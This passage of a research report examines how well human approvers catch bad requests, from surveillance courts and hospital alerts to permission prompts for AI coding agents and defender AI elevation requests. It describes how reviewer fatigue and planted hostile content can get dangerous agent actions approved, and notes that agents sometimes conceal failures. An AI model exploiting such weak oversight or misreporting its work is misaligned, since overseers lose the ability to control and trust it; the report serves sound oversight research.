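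Several differences could explain the gap. Seven of the 18 actions were bad, so participants saw one every few prompts. The prompts described each action in plain language, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Approving was also the participants' whole job, whereas a developer is trying to get a program written. Some of the overreach was a matter of preference. Of the 34 people who judged every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call raises the catch rate to about 68%.

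In another group, a model screened the actions first and passed only ten to the participants, including all seven that overreached. These participants still approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every action. Showing people fewer prompts did not make them stricter, although groups of 44 and 34 people are too small to rule out a modest effect.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reviewing defeats the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". People probably overstate how careful they are, and even a careful reader may not recognize a dangerous command.

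Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful with its permission prompts. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy in a given kind of work also tended to look less closely at the prompts for that work.

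Knowing about security or privacy problems with agents didn't make developers review actions more closely either. Of those who knew of such a problem, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. A similar difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and click through more prompts. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did, so most of the others would have had trouble finding a bad approval afterwards.

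Anthropic also examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It used a model to grade the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

The comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the type of work. A model that grades harm may also misjudge what a user has authorized in the same ways auto mode does. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have turned up in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, which reverses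 the ranking. Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates, so nobody outside the company can check whether this happened.

### Habituation to repeated warnings

Habituation is a declining response to a repeated stimulus. According to the leading theory, the brain builds a model of the stimulus, compares each new instance with it and suppresses the response when the two match. This happens automatically, so a person can stop looking at warnings without consciously deciding to.

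*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments on how people respond to repeated warnings. In one, participants viewed computer security warnings in a laboratory over a five-day working week while researchers scanned their brains and tracked their eye movements. Their attention declined over the week and recovered only partly between days. In the other, participants installed apps on their own mobile devices over three weeks and saw warnings about the private data each app requested. They heeded the warnings less and less as the experiment went on.

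Some participants saw warnings that kept changing in appearance, for example with an added symbol, a red background or a jiggling motion. They habituated more slowly and were still heeding the warnings at a high rate after three weeks. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), from the researchers' own institution, the BYU Marriott School of Business, puts the improvement at 20%. *From Warning to Wallpaper*, a companion study, tested similar designs using brain scans of 25 people and the mouse movements of 80 people at their own computers, and again found less habituation to the changing warnings. A new look can make a developer notice a prompt without helping them understand what the command does.

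Vance and colleagues also describe an older experiment that resembles Anthropic's. In 2013, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same dialog box many times in quick succession, then changed its text. Only 14% noticed immediately. When the researchers later varied how often the box appeared, the highest frequency reduced the share who noticed by about two-thirds. The participants were online workers rather than developers, and noticing new text is different from refusing a dangerous command. But the result makes Anthropic's 13.6% easier to believe, because it comes from researchers with no product to defend.

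*The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments in which habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings. The remedy was to make warnings look different from notifications or require a different kind of response. In Anthropic's study, the dangerous prompt differed from the routine ones only in its text.

Something similar may happen over months when people review an agent's finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. From the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the period.

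Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, partly because the reviewers who became more lenient also commented less. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, and the study did not directly measure code quality. The median time to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which the researchers attribute mainly to longer queues.

### Missing what is rare

People often miss things that seldom appear, even when they know exactly what to look for. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, tested this with an experiment modelled on tasks such as finding knives in luggage. Participants looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures. When half of the displays contained a tool, they missed 7% of the tools. When only one display in 100 did, they missed 30% and were much quicker to decide that a display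 was empty. Some of these misses come from haste, because people can catch them when allowed to correct their last answer.

People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rarer. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game whose players had to spot 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Trained professionals are also susceptible. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* says researchers have found the effect in radiologists and airport screeners.

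One cause may be that attention drifts when nothing happens. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) recorded how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that mind wandering accounted for most of the misses. That would also explain why the effect is so hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and other researchers, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also produced more false alarms.

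These percentages don't transfer directly to permission prompts. A developer reads a line of text instead of searching a picture, and nobody had told Anthropic's testers to look for dangerous commands. The testers missed 86% of them, far more than the 30% missed in the original experiment, so rarity probably isn't the whole explanation. Habituation, distraction by the coding task and failure to understand the command may all have contributed.

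### How auto mode decides

Auto mode lets some actions through without review, including reading and searching files, editing files inside the current project (where the developer can undo the change), and anything a narrow standing rule already permits. Auto mode suspends the very broad rules that many users have written. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each action.

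The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, it reexamines the action, reasoning step by step before deciding. It applies more than twenty rules against actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the organization or weakening security, and it checks whether the user authorized the action.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. Anthropic left these out so that the agent's arguments or text on a hostile web page could not sway the classifier toward approval. The surveillance court's judges, by contrast, had to rely on the requester's account of Carter Page. Anthropic's omissions sometimes leave the classifier without a fact it needs, but in the company's tests of overeager actions,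 the classifier performed worse when given the omitted material.

| Test | Bad actions | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions, March 2026 | 52 | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data, March 2026 | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Planted commands from the tester study, August 2026 | 1,053 | 11% |
| Invented attacks by Apollo Research, before and after improvements | not given | 12%, then 7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most realistic of these figures but also the least precise, because with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In some of the 52 cases, an employee had already blocked the action by refusing it at the prompt. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic wrote in the spring that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful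 human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

Other tests gave mixed results. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, which describes itself as the first independent evaluation of auto mode, used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 prompt injection attempts, and none succeeded against the Claude models running in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, so the result reflects the models' own resistance more than the reviewer's effectiveness.

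Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode is better than asking people to approve a constant stream of actions. But 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through, he notes, and he wants more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. For now, he prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Running agents in a sandbox, which restricts what their commands can reach, also reduces the number of permission prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure of 84% fewer prompts when a sandbox replaces individual approval.

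Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans in August. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, except under a special configuration for health data, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Humans still make some of the decisions. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. In March the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, if one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier catches 83% of those, only about one block in six is justified. A developer who learns that most blocks are false alarms has reason to approve the next one without checking it, just as a doctor facing a screen of drug warnings has reason to dismiss them.

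The developer may still do better at this point than Anthropic's testers did, because the developer will have seen fewer routine prompts and the repeated blocks serve as a warning. Anthropic has not published a catch rate for people in that position. Its testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode would have blocked, but they had no warning that those commands were suspect.

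## What separates real checks from formal ones, and which remedies have evidence

The seven cases run from judges who each see about two surveillance applications a month to developers who may see hundreds of prompts a day. They also differ in what the approver knows, what a refusal costs and whether anyone reports mistakes back. (For hospitals, refusing means heeding a warning instead of overriding it.)

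| Case | Requests per approver | Time per request | Information from outside the request | Cost of refusing | Feedback on mistakes | Evidence that approval changed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US surveillance court, 2025 | About 23 a year per judge | About a week in all; reading time unknown | An outside adviser in a few cases | Low, since most objections come before the final filing | Rare | Judges changed or refused 39% of proposals |
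| Carter Page applications | One for each of four judges | Not published | None about the omitted facts | Low | An Inspector General's report in 2019 | An official's questions added a footnote; judges approved all four |
| Utah search warrants | About 100 a year per judge | Median of 3 minutes | None | A few minutes to give a reason | Almost none | Judges refused about 7%, most of which later passed |
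| FBI searches for Americans | 7,413 search terms in 2025; number of attorneys unknown | Not published | Not reported | Possible conflict with the attorney's own employer | Two reviews of every logged search | Searches fell 90% in 2024, for several possible reasons |
| Dutch, British and Canadian reviewers | 4,615 a year for the Dutch board; 14 for Canada's commissioner | Usually under a week in the Netherlands | Technical experts in the Netherlands and UK | Full written reasons and a possible appeal in the Netherlands | Some, when a Dutch service asks for renewal | Refusals of 4.5% (Dutch) and 0.2% (British); part of one in 14 (Canadian) |
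| Hospital overrides | More than 20 warnings a shift for some nurses | Seconds | The patient and the chart | Delay in treatment | Rare, since few overrides do visible harm | Prescribers accepted between 5% and 40% of warnings |
| AI coding agents | Dozens or hundreds a day | Often seconds | The developer's knowledge of the project | The agent's work stops | Rare, since few developers audit their agents | Testers refused 13.6% of planted dangerous commands |

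In most of these cases, the approver relies on what the requester has written and rarely learns which approvals were mistakes. The FBI is the main exception to this lack of feedback. The cases differ most in workload, but a light workload isn't enough to make a check real. Each judge in the Page case had a single application and still lacked the decisive facts. The seven cases differ in too many ways to show which condition matters most.

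Planted test requests are the remedy with the best experimental evidence of raising the catch rate, though the experiments involved searching pictures. A second approver can also raise it if the two work independently, but studies of nurses suggest this is uncommon. Information from outside the request can expose defects that no one could find by reading it, but the evidence comes from individual cases. After-the-fact audits work mainly by deterrence. Larger requests, opposing advocates and rotation are still proposals, with little or no testing of whether they help approvers catch more.

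### Fewer and larger requests

The simplest remedy for an overloaded approver is to send them fewer requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models the approver's attention as a limited budget that harmless requests use up along with dangerous ones. Turan, an independent researcher, labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might take: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as forbidden. Software gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a set threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a reviewer.

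Turan first treats the reviewer as perfect. If letting a forbidden action through costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the cheapest policy is to send the reviewer almost everything. The next step adds fatigue. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first *C* reviews, then becomes less reliable by two percentage points per review until reliability reaches 20%. After *n* reviews, it is

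*r*(*n*) = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)]

With *C* at 25, the reviewer catches half of the dangerous actions by the 50th review and only a fifth by the 65th. Sending everything is then no longer the safest policy:

| Reviews before fatigue starts (*C*) | Safest share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
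|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges, and no human reviewers took part. The percentages don't transfer to real work, because two-thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous. Where nearly all requests are harmless, it is probably safest to review a much smaller share.

The order of the requests also matters. In the model, each review weakens only later reviews, so if the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, adding harmless ones at the end of the queue would do no damage. A working agent can't usually wait for someone to sort its requests, but an approver who reviews them in batches could start with the riskiest.

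An attacker could exploit the same fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. Turan simulated this with *C* at 25. When the system sent the reviewer 88% of harmless actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one through 40% of the time, and a longer queue raised this to about 80%. When the system sent 26%, the attacker needed about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer began to tire. But sending the reviewer fewer actions means raising the threshold, and a malicious action disguised well enough to score below it would run without review.

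Cutting requests also requires agreement on which ones are safe to skip. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions three times, each time simulating a reviewer with a different attitude to risk. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, while the cautious one labeled 45 safe. Human reviewers may agree more or less than the simulated ones, but an organization would have to resolve such disagreements before it could calculate its catch rate.

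Evidence from real people is mixed. Prescribers accepted more drug warnings where the software left out unimportant ones, but people who supervised an imaginary assistant were no stricter when a model had screened out most of the harmless actions.

Larger requests are another way to reduce the number of decisions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes, but doesn't test, having an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show the reviewer all the changes together. This lets the reviewer see how the actions fit together, which matters because a command that reads a password may look harmless until a later one publishes it. However, batch review comes too late for actions that can't be undone, and a reviewer who likes the first half of a large request may approve the rest without checking it properly, as some Utah judges may have done.

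### Planted test requests

Many airports test their baggage screeners with threat image projection. The software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, and screeners who spot it then learn that it was a test. Many airports apply the EU's rules by requiring screeners who find too few of the fake threats to retrain and pass an examination before returning to work, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

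In a study at a European airport, screeners found 88% of the fake threats in test images. Few authorization regimes measure in this way how often reviewers catch problems on the job. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 test images, they judged that 34% looked artificial or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. If the threats in such images are easier to spot, screeners would find fewer than 88% of real weapons.

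A test that measures performance may also improve it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports four experiments in which students searched for a letter among similar shapes. In a typical version, the researchers added 50 displays that always contained a target to 150 ordinary ones. The added displays raised the share of ordinary targets that students found from 68.0% to 75.6% in one experiment and from 68.7% to 74.4% in another, with no measurable rise in false alarms. The benefit didn't depend on telling students how they had done, so it probably came from making targets seem less rare.

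Students improved only at finding the planted target. When they had to look for both a T and an O but the extra displays contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other. If the same holds for permission prompts, planting commands that delete files would make developers better at noticing deletions but not leaked passwords.

The same paper cites research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted threat image projection compared with those that didn't. This result is encouraging, but screening performance data are classified, so outsiders can't check how large or lasting the gain is.

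Planted tests can also make people refuse more requests of every kind. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) compared planted tests with the Australian practice of having two radiologists read each breast X-ray. In their laboratory version, one person read each image and used the time saved to read extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%. With spots that resembled tumours, people found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and they were apparently no better at telling images with targets from those without. The study was small, with 14 people as the initial readers, but Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial because of its results.

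Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, give a reason to expect this pattern. They combined 29 publications and found that when targets are rare, people become much more willing to answer "nothing there", while their ability to tell targets from other items doesn't reliably change. The shift was larger in studies that told people after every search whether they had been right, perhaps because they were nearly always told there had been nothing to find. This suggests telling approvers about the tests they miss without telling them that each routine approval was correct. However, the feedback comparison is between different studies, and the smaller ones tended to report larger shifts, which may exaggerate the average.

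Extra wrongful refusals can easily outnumber the extra catches. If 100 of 100,000 requests are bad, raising the catch rate from 68% to 76% stops eight more of them. If the tests also make the approver refuse one more good request in every hundred, that adds 999 wrongful refusals. This may be justified to stop a bomb or the deletion of a company's records, but not to stop most smaller harms.

A tester needs roughly 60 planted requests to measure a catch rate of about 80% to within ten percentage points. That is practical for a developer who answers hundreds of prompts a day, but a surveillance court judge sees about 23 applications a year. A court would also have to agree to the test in advance, because otherwise an officer who submitted an invented affidavit would be lying under oath.

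Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries" and propose giving reviewers who miss one a break, a different task or retraining. They warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people who know how they are being measured may aim to score well rather than review well.

### A second approver

Suppose that an approver misses 80% of bad requests, and that a second approver, who also misses 80%, must consent as well. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and the catch rate rises from 20% to 36%. If the second approver relies on the first, the share missed stays near 80%. In general, if each approver misses a share *m*, the share that both miss is

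*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always miss the same requests. With *ρ* at 0.5, two approvers who each miss 80% jointly miss 72%.

Even two independent approvers may catch no more bad requests than one if each leaves the work to the other. If sharing the job raises each one's miss rate from 80% to 90%, the pair misses 81% of bad requests, slightly more than one approver did alone. If each misses 80% and a refused requester can try the second approver, with only one approval needed, 96% of bad requests get through.

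Hospitals have used this remedy for decades by having two nurses check a drug before giving it. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in hospital. Most nurses did the required double-checks, but rarely independently. In a "primed" check, the second nurse has already heard or seen the first one's answer. Primed checks did not reduce errors or their severity compared with a single check, according to the abstract reprinted by IVTeam, an intravenous therapy website. Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

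When nurses double-checked without being required to, errors were fewer and less serious, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study. Nurses who choose to check may do it more thoughtfully, but they may also be more careful in general, so the second nurse's check may explain little of the difference.

Other research is inconclusive. PSNet, a US patient safety site, reports that *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) covered 13 studies, of which three were of high quality and only one of those showed fewer errors with double checking. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) replied that the review mainly showed a lack of good studies and shouldn't dissuade hospitals from using independent checks judiciously. That is reasonable for independent checks, but it doesn't support primed ones,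 in which the second checker already knows the first checker's result.

*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 drugs with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking, or one error prevented for about every 1,160 double-checks. At 6.4 minutes per double-check, preventing one error would take about 124 hours. This estimate is rough because the error rates and the checking time come from different hospitals, but it supports reserving double-checks for drugs where a mistake could be fatal.

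Part of the problem is that the second check often doesn't happen or covers very little. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that nurses did between about 50% and almost 100% of required double-checks, depending on the setting. Obstacles included interruptions, time pressure and the lack of a second nurse, and a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioids, hospital staff completed a median of one of the seven items in a double-check.

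Reminders, training with feedback and barcode systems increased the number of checks in the few studies that Zhao and colleagues found. But many studies count a check as done when someone records it, so these measures may have produced more signatures without more independent checks.

Experiments on visual search also disagree about whether a second person helps. Chen and Howe cite earlier work in which two searchers tended to miss the same targets. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites a laboratory version of breast screening in which two readers missed significantly fewer targets than one. *Errors in visual search* suggests how both results could be true. People missed clearly visible targets almost at random, so a second look has a good chance of finding them. They missed faint targets more consistently, and a second person with the same eyesight and training may well miss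 them too. By analogy, a second approver should help most with defects that are easy to see.

A regime can make the second check more independent by hiding the first approver's decision. Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest that a person working with an AI system record their own view before seeing its recommendation. Two approvers working separately will also refuse more good requests than one would. If each wrongly refuses 2% of these, together they refuse nearly 4%.

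### An opposing advocate

In an ex parte regime, nobody has the job of arguing for refusal. An opposing advocate would do this, as the defence does at a trial, and could raise objections a busy approver might miss. The US surveillance court's outside advisers come closest to this role, although they advise the judges and don't represent the target.

The best evidence for advisers is the handful of cases in which they took part, or in which the government withdrew or changed a request because an adviser might take part. Advisers may therefore deter weak requests as well as help judges catch them. But most of these cases raised novel legal questions, and the court might have objected without an adviser, so comparing them with routine cases would exaggerate the advisers' effect.

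A fairer test would assign advocates at random to half of the routine applications. With about 257 applications a year, the court could reliably detect a difference of about 17 percentage points in the share of proposals that judges change. A smaller effect would take several years to detect, and even a large one wouldn't show whether the extra changes fixed serious defects.

Advocates cost money and delay decisions. A delay of many months, as in the dispute over the word "facilities", may be acceptable for a new interpretation of the law, but a hospital can't argue over every drug warning. An advocate who sees only the application also can't point out what it omits, so even a good one would have missed the main omissions in the Page case.

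### Information the requester did not supply

The catch rate depends on how many defects the approver can see and how many of those the approver notices. If *v* is the share of bad requests with a visible defect, and *d* is the share of those that the approver notices, then

*c* = *vd*

If only 40% of bad requests have a visible defect, even a perfect reader can catch no more than 40% of them. Because better reading raises only *d*, raising *v* requires information from another source, which the other agency's account of Page would have provided.

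Such information can be easy to get. A form requiring a public registration number, and software to look it up, could have exposed the GAO's fake medical device before anyone at Coast IRB read the rest of the request. Mitchell and colleagues propose similar automatic checks for AI agents. They also want someone to compare an agent's summary of its work with the raw log of its actions, because agents sometimes conceal their failures.

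In Anthropic's tests, giving the automated reviewer more information from the requester made it worse at catching overeager actions. A human approver might also do better by looking at the facts before reading the requester's argument, though nobody seems to have tested this on permission prompts.

Outside information is harder to get when it is secret or scattered. To look for omissions in an FBI application, a reviewer has to read the case file and recognize which facts weaken the application. The Justice Department tries to do this in its completeness reviews of a small number of applications, but it isn't known whether these reviews have reduced omissions.

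### After-the-fact audits with consequences

An audit after approval comes too late to stop the request it examines. It can still deter the next bad request if the requester expects to lose something. Suppose again that a bad request gains the requester *G* if approved and costs *L* if refused. If auditors find an approved bad request with probability *a* and impose a penalty *P*, filing it pays on average when

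(1 − *c*)(*G* − *aP*) > *cL*

If an approver catches 20% of bad requests and *L* equals *G*, requesters gain on average from filing bad requests when there are no audits. If auditors find one in ten of the bad requests that were approved, the penalty must be more than 7.5 times the gain to deter requesters. If auditors find all of them, the penalty need only exceed three-quarters of the gain. An organization can therefore choose between auditing widely with mild penalties and auditing rarely with severe ones, provided that requesters know both the odds of being caught and the penalty.

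Audits of the FBI's searches for Americans are the best example of wide checking backed by a penalty. They may account for part of the fall in searches, but nobody can separate their effect from that of the other new rules. The four Norwegian hospital trusts rarely checked their access logs, so *a* was close to zero there.

Audits can also raise the catch rate if approvers learn from the results. A Utah judge who was told each month which approved warrants had lacked probable cause could look for the same defects in new applications. But none of the audits in the seven cases is known to have had this effect, and most report on the requester rather than the approver.

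An organization that punishes approvers only for bad approvals gives them an incentive to refuse every doubtful request. Auditing a sample of refusals as well would discourage this. Requesters can also become overcautious, as some Norwegian hospital staff did about opening records.

### Rotation and separate roles

Most of the arguments for rotating approvers concern fatigue and loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues start from what Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. She argued that the more a system does, the less practice its operator gets and the less able they are to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, shifts, and rotation between tasks or between doing the same task with and without AI. They also want people to keep practising the underlying work unaided, since someone who no longer writes code may not recognize a dangerous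 change to it.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that poor approvals could make AI systems harder to oversee. A tired reviewer may approve any fluent explanation. If developers then train the system on those approvals as signs of success, it may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept. The researchers present this as a risk but don't demonstrate it. If they are right, developers who train on approvals should first check them against an independent measure, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.

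Rest alone probably can't fix a weak check, since even Anthropic's fresh testers approved most of the dangerous commands. Rotating reviewers between tasks might do more, but Mitchell and colleagues cite no trial of rotation for people who approve an AI agent's actions.

Rotation may also lose useful knowledge. Canada's single Intelligence Commissioner could remember an agency's past omissions and check whether it had corrected them, while each judge in the Page case saw only one application. If requesters know the approvers' schedule, they can wait for a lenient approver, as some Utah officers did. Assigning requests at random would prevent that without overworking anyone.

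Separating roles is meant to remove the approver's incentive to say yes. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the overseer should not benefit from the approval, and that employers should stop rewarding the sheer volume of output. The FBI's compliance improved after it left most approvals to attorneys, which offers some support for separating roles, but other rules changed in the same period.

This separation is hard to achieve for a developer who uses a coding agent, because the person who answers the prompts also wants the program finished. An employer could send the few most dangerous requests to a colleague on another project, but that would delay the work and interrupt someone who knows less about the code. Companies that sell agents may have little reason to add such obstacles. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too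 heavily on AI.

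## Human sign-off on a defending AI's requests for more access

A defender AI protects computers and networks by taking actions such as blocking a suspicious connection. If its normal permissions are too narrow to stop an intrusion, it may send a person an elevation request, which asks for temporary extra permissions. The person who answers is in much the same position as a developer answering a coding agent's permission prompts, except that a refusal may help an attacker who is already inside the network. Nobody appears to have measured how many bad elevation requests people catch, so any estimate has to rely on evidence from other settings.

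### A request in the middle of the night

Suppose a company has 5,000 computers. At 2:10 a.m., its defending AI detects that an administrator's account has logged in to 14 of them within three minutes. The AI concludes that someone has stolen the administrator's password and requests three permissions from the analyst on duty.

| Permission | Reason given by the AI | What the analyst can check quickly | Cost if the request is wrong |
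|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the 14 computers (cut them off from the network) | An intruder is using them | Whether the logins happened, and what each computer does | Lost work, or worse if one of them handles payments |
| Reset the administrator's password | Someone else has it | Whether the administrator made the logins | The company's own administrator can't get in |
| Read restricted e-mail logs | The intruder probably got in through a message | Which people and dates the logs cover | Private information gets out, which nobody can undo |

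The analyst may be able to settle much of this by phoning the administrator. If he says he was installing an update, the alarm was false, but if he was asleep, the first two requests look sound. The third is harder because she would have to judge whether the AI needs the e-mail logs at all. She also can't see what the AI left out, such as an identical burst of logins on the same night last month.

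An attacker can also cause a bad request. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes an agent that installs security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and tidy up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, deleting logs that might have exposed the insider. Security specialists call it a confused deputy problem when someone with few permissions gets a trusted system to do what they can't do themselves.

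An attacker could use a defender AI as a deputy because the AI has to read material that attackers write, such as e-mails and file names. By planting false signs of an intrusion, the attacker might get the AI to ask for the company's own administrators to be locked out. The analyst would then check the request against real log entries that the attacker had caused.

### How long the attack allows

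A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, gives some idea of the time available for human review. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A ten-minute review would take about 1% of the median run time and 3% of the fastest.

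The analyst can make a phone call only after the AI raises the alarm. If the alarm came 95% of the way through the fastest run, she would have 16 minutes left.

The simulation may also be a poor guide to real attacks. The network had automated protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond. The models' safeguards were off. Mathur also reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error started the models further inside the network than AISI had intended. AISI cautions that a real attacker would have to avoid or outpace the defenders. An attacker who expected a quick response might hurry, or might go slowly to avoid setting off an alarm.

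Requests also tend to arrive together during an attack. If the AI sends 60 in an hour and each takes three minutes to review, a single analyst clears 20 in that hour and answers the last of the 60 two hours after the AI sent it. By then the intruder may have moved on to other computers.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the test by urging organizations to detect and respond to suspicious activity rapidly. It also said they should be able to isolate compromised systems while keeping critical services running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Responding quickly and keeping services running conflict when a person has to approve each isolation, because waiting gives the intruder time and approving too readily may take down the service the company is trying to protect.

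### Current practice and official advice

An organization can let security software on a computer block a known malicious program by itself and reserve human approval for bigger steps, such as shutting down a server. Some toolkits for building AI agents also let the approver edit a request, so the analyst could isolate 13 of the computers and leave the payment server connected while she investigates.

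The six agencies behind the guidance that CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May advise that the people who design or run an AI agent, rather than the agent itself, should decide which of its actions need approval. They want a human to approve any high-impact action, and they suggest checkpoints for system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. For privileged actions they recommend "just-in-time" credentials, which the agent receives when it needs them and loses when the job is done. They also recommend checking the agent's authority for each request, since an attacker can exploit a permission that the system verified only at start-up.

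In the example, the AI would have no standing permission to reset passwords. The analyst's approval would produce a credential that worked for one account and expired within minutes.

Two parts of the advice fit a defender AI badly. The agencies say organizations should use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A company that took this literally would not let an AI isolate servers or read restricted logs, even with human approval. The agencies also want agents to stop and ask a human when they are uncertain. That is a safe default for an agent that pays invoices, but an intruder won't stop while the defender waits. Hospitals face a similar problem with patient records, but they grant access when in doubt.

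The guidance recommends human approval without any evidence on how many bad requests approvers catch.

### Two hundred requests a day

If the defending AI makes 200 requests a day and 1% are bad, an ideal approver would refuse two a day. The table applies three catch rates from Anthropic's study of coding agents, in which paid testers and an automated reviewer judged the same planted commands.

| Source of the catch rate | Catch rate | Bad requests approved per day | Bad requests approved per year |
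|---|---|---|---|
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 1.9 | About 690 |
| All testers | 13.6% | 1.7 | About 630 |
| Automated reviewer | 89% | 0.2 | About 80 |

Even the automated reviewer would let a bad request through every four or five days. The company couldn't tell the three apart by their approval rates, which would all lie between 99.1% and 99.95% if none of them refused a good request.

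One analyst working an eight-hour shift without a break would have 2.4 minutes for each of the 200 requests. That is less than the median Utah judge spends on a search warrant, and it doesn't leave time to phone anyone.

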